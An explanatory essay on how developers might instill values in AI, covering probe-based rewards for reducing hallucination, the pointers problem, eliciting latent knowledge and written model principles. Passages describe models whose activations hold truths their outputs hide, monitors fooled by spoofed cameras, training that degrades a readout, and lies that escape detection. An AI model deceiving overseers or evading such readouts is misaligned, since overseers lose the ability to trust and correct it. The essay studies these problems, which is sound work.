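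He is more doubtful in the later *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, where he warns against expecting too much from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Some of what a brain-like AI learns may be very hard to describe, like the thousands of unspoken rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses. Programmers would also have millions of entries in the world model to examine. If each took an expert an hour, five million would take 2,500 years of full-time work. Because the AI would keep learning, its programmers would have to keep pausing it to look again, while a less careful company let its own AI run at full speed.

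Scale seems the least serious of these doubts for the 2023 plan, which needs only one concept. Language models can also draft descriptions of features, so the work is less limited by expert time than it was. Continual learning is a bigger problem. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes says he really dislikes how the plan conflicts with continual learning, because the programmers instill a desire once and then have to hope it survives whatever the AI learns later. He is also unnerved that the AI's motives would be unlike those of any agent that has ever existed.

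### A probe as the source of reward

Developers can instead leave the value function alone and use a probe's output as the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to hallucinate less, meaning to present fewer false statements as fact.

The researchers had Gemma write long answers to questions about biology, law, history and other subjects. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. These probes use activations from many words at once, so they are more complicated than the tree direction.

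One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false. When a claim looks doubtful, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.

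After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. The total breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its answer made it more accurate in the rest | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions dealt with false claims | 13 |

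The 58 per cent overstates the reward's effect. It includes the gain from choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction, and the original Gemma already managed a reduction of roughly 31 per cent with the same monitoring and with corrections inserted into its answers. The 10 points are the most direct measure of how the reward changed the model's own behaviour. Gemma's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before, so saying less doesn't explain the improvement. The probes still missed 44 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations, and Gemma mishandled 42 per cent of those they caught.

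The probes were cheap, though, costing about $3,818 to compute the rewards for the first 300 steps, against an estimated $344,064 if Gemini had judged every attempt. When the researchers chose among 256 attempts at each correction, the attempts the probes scored highest succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those Gemma rated highest in words. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of a correction that was missing from its ratings. One weakness is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final marks, although the researchers also audited the labels by hand.

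*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also used probes as a training signal, and describes evidence that training a model against a readout can make the readout less reliable.

### Wentworth's pointers problem

Someone who wants a friend to be happy cares about the actual friend, but can specify that wish only in terms of their mental picture of the friend. They can't observe the friend's happiness directly and have to infer it from what the friend says and does. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls the resulting difficulty the pointers problem. People's values depend on things in their own models of the world, and it is unclear what those things correspond to in reality or in an AI's model, which may divide the world up differently.

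Suppose a farmer wants an AI to keep her land healthy. The AI predicts what the soil will do using 400 variables for nutrients, fungi and moisture, and none of them is health. A probe fitted to fields she has called healthy will find a combination of these variables that matches her labels, but many other combinations would match them too. After she switches to a new fertiliser, two of those combinations may classify the same field differently, and she may not know which one she meant.

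Byrnes considered a related worry, that an AI could satisfy its values by fooling itself. He argued that someone who loves the moon wouldn't tape a paper circle to the ceiling and decide to believe it was the moon, because they would judge that plan by their present concept of the moon, which the paper doesn't fit. A commenter answered that this protects people only as far as their concept is good. If you can't tell a real smile from a forced one, in practice you will pursue upturned lips. That seems right, and it makes the farmer's case harder than the moon lover's, because her AI could ruin the soil without deceiving itself, just by using a mixture that had always worked before.

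### Whether a readout follows the facts or people's beliefs

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. If the AI tracked the theft, its activations contain the information that the diamond is gone. The people watching would like a way to read that information from the activations.

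Researchers could fit a readout to 1,000 labelled recordings in which the camera always showed the truth. A readout for "the diamond is in the vault" and a readout for "a person watching the camera would think the diamond is in the vault" would both get all 1,000 right, so the labels can't distinguish between them. The two readouts would give different answers if a thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, but people would label that recording wrongly, so adding it to the training set would favour the wrong readout.

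Prasad and colleagues' probes have the same ambiguity, because Gemini assigned their labels after a web search. If many websites repeat a mistake, a probe that classifies the mistake as true matches the labels better than one that classifies it as false.

There is some evidence that models represent the truth separately from what they say. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites earlier studies in which researchers could read the truth from a model's activations when its output was false, including cases where they instructed the model to lie. The researchers in such studies can tell that the readout works because they know the right answers, but a readout would be most valuable for questions that nobody can check.

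### Concepts that shift as the AI learns

Further training can also change the direction that represents a concept in the network. *Honesty Is a Race* cites Nabi (2026), who found that after training with a common reinforcement learning method, a newly fitted probe was as accurate as the earlier one but pointed in a different direction.

In the three-activation model, suppose that more training turns the tree direction from (1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). With both scaled to length 1, their overlap is

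(1 × 0 + 0 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) ÷ (√2 × √2) = 0.5.

The old probe now picks up half of the signal, and it does not use the second activation, which has become important. Codes in brains drift in a similar way.

The shift is not always large. Prasad and colleagues' reward probes worked about equally well on the trained Gemma and the original. But that was after 360 training steps, and a brain-like AI might keep learning for years.

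Fitting a new probe solves the problem if someone can supply fresh labels. A predictor might also update itself, like the gosling's in the earlier example. When a reader suggested something similar, Byrnes imagined a rule that retrains the predictor whenever it is more than 95 per cent confident. He thought the predictor might keep tracking the right concept, or might gradually start responding to odd patterns in noise, because no independent signal would correct it.

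New labels don't help when the things a concept covers stop occurring together. Health, freedom and contentment mostly go together in the videos an AI might learn from, so "human flourishing" can cover all of them. An AI that later found a way to increase one by reducing the others would have to decide which one it valued. Byrnes says his plan gives the programmers no control over that decision. He also concedes that such an AI might stop people from changing themselves into something that no longer matched its concept of a human.

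### Principles written in words

Developers of language models can avoid much of the search for a concept, because the models have already learned from human writing how to use words. Writing "be honest" activates a model's concept of honesty even if nobody knows where the model represents it, just as a warning about a spider activates the concept of a spider in the child at school.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic write down how they want their models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

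The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 explains its reasons more fully. Anthropic wants Claude to understand the considerations well enough to construct the rules itself. The document uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts, since it learned from human text. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training.

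Written principles solve the problem of finding a concept such as honesty, but they don't make a system value it. A con artist understands honesty well and uses that understanding to seem honest. A language model can also write a liar's lines as fluently as a truthful witness's. Training has to supply the preference for honesty, but like reward code, it can penalise only the lies that somebody detects.

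OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic says Claude's behaviour may not always match the ideals in its constitution.

Words also leave much unspecified about what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the Spec warns against following instructions only literally, but also against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This is a sensible way to handle the pointers problem when the model can ask the user, but it helps less when the user has left the model to finish a long task overnight.

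Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. A model would learn more from an example in which honesty and care conflict, such as a dying man asking whether his unpublished novel is any good.
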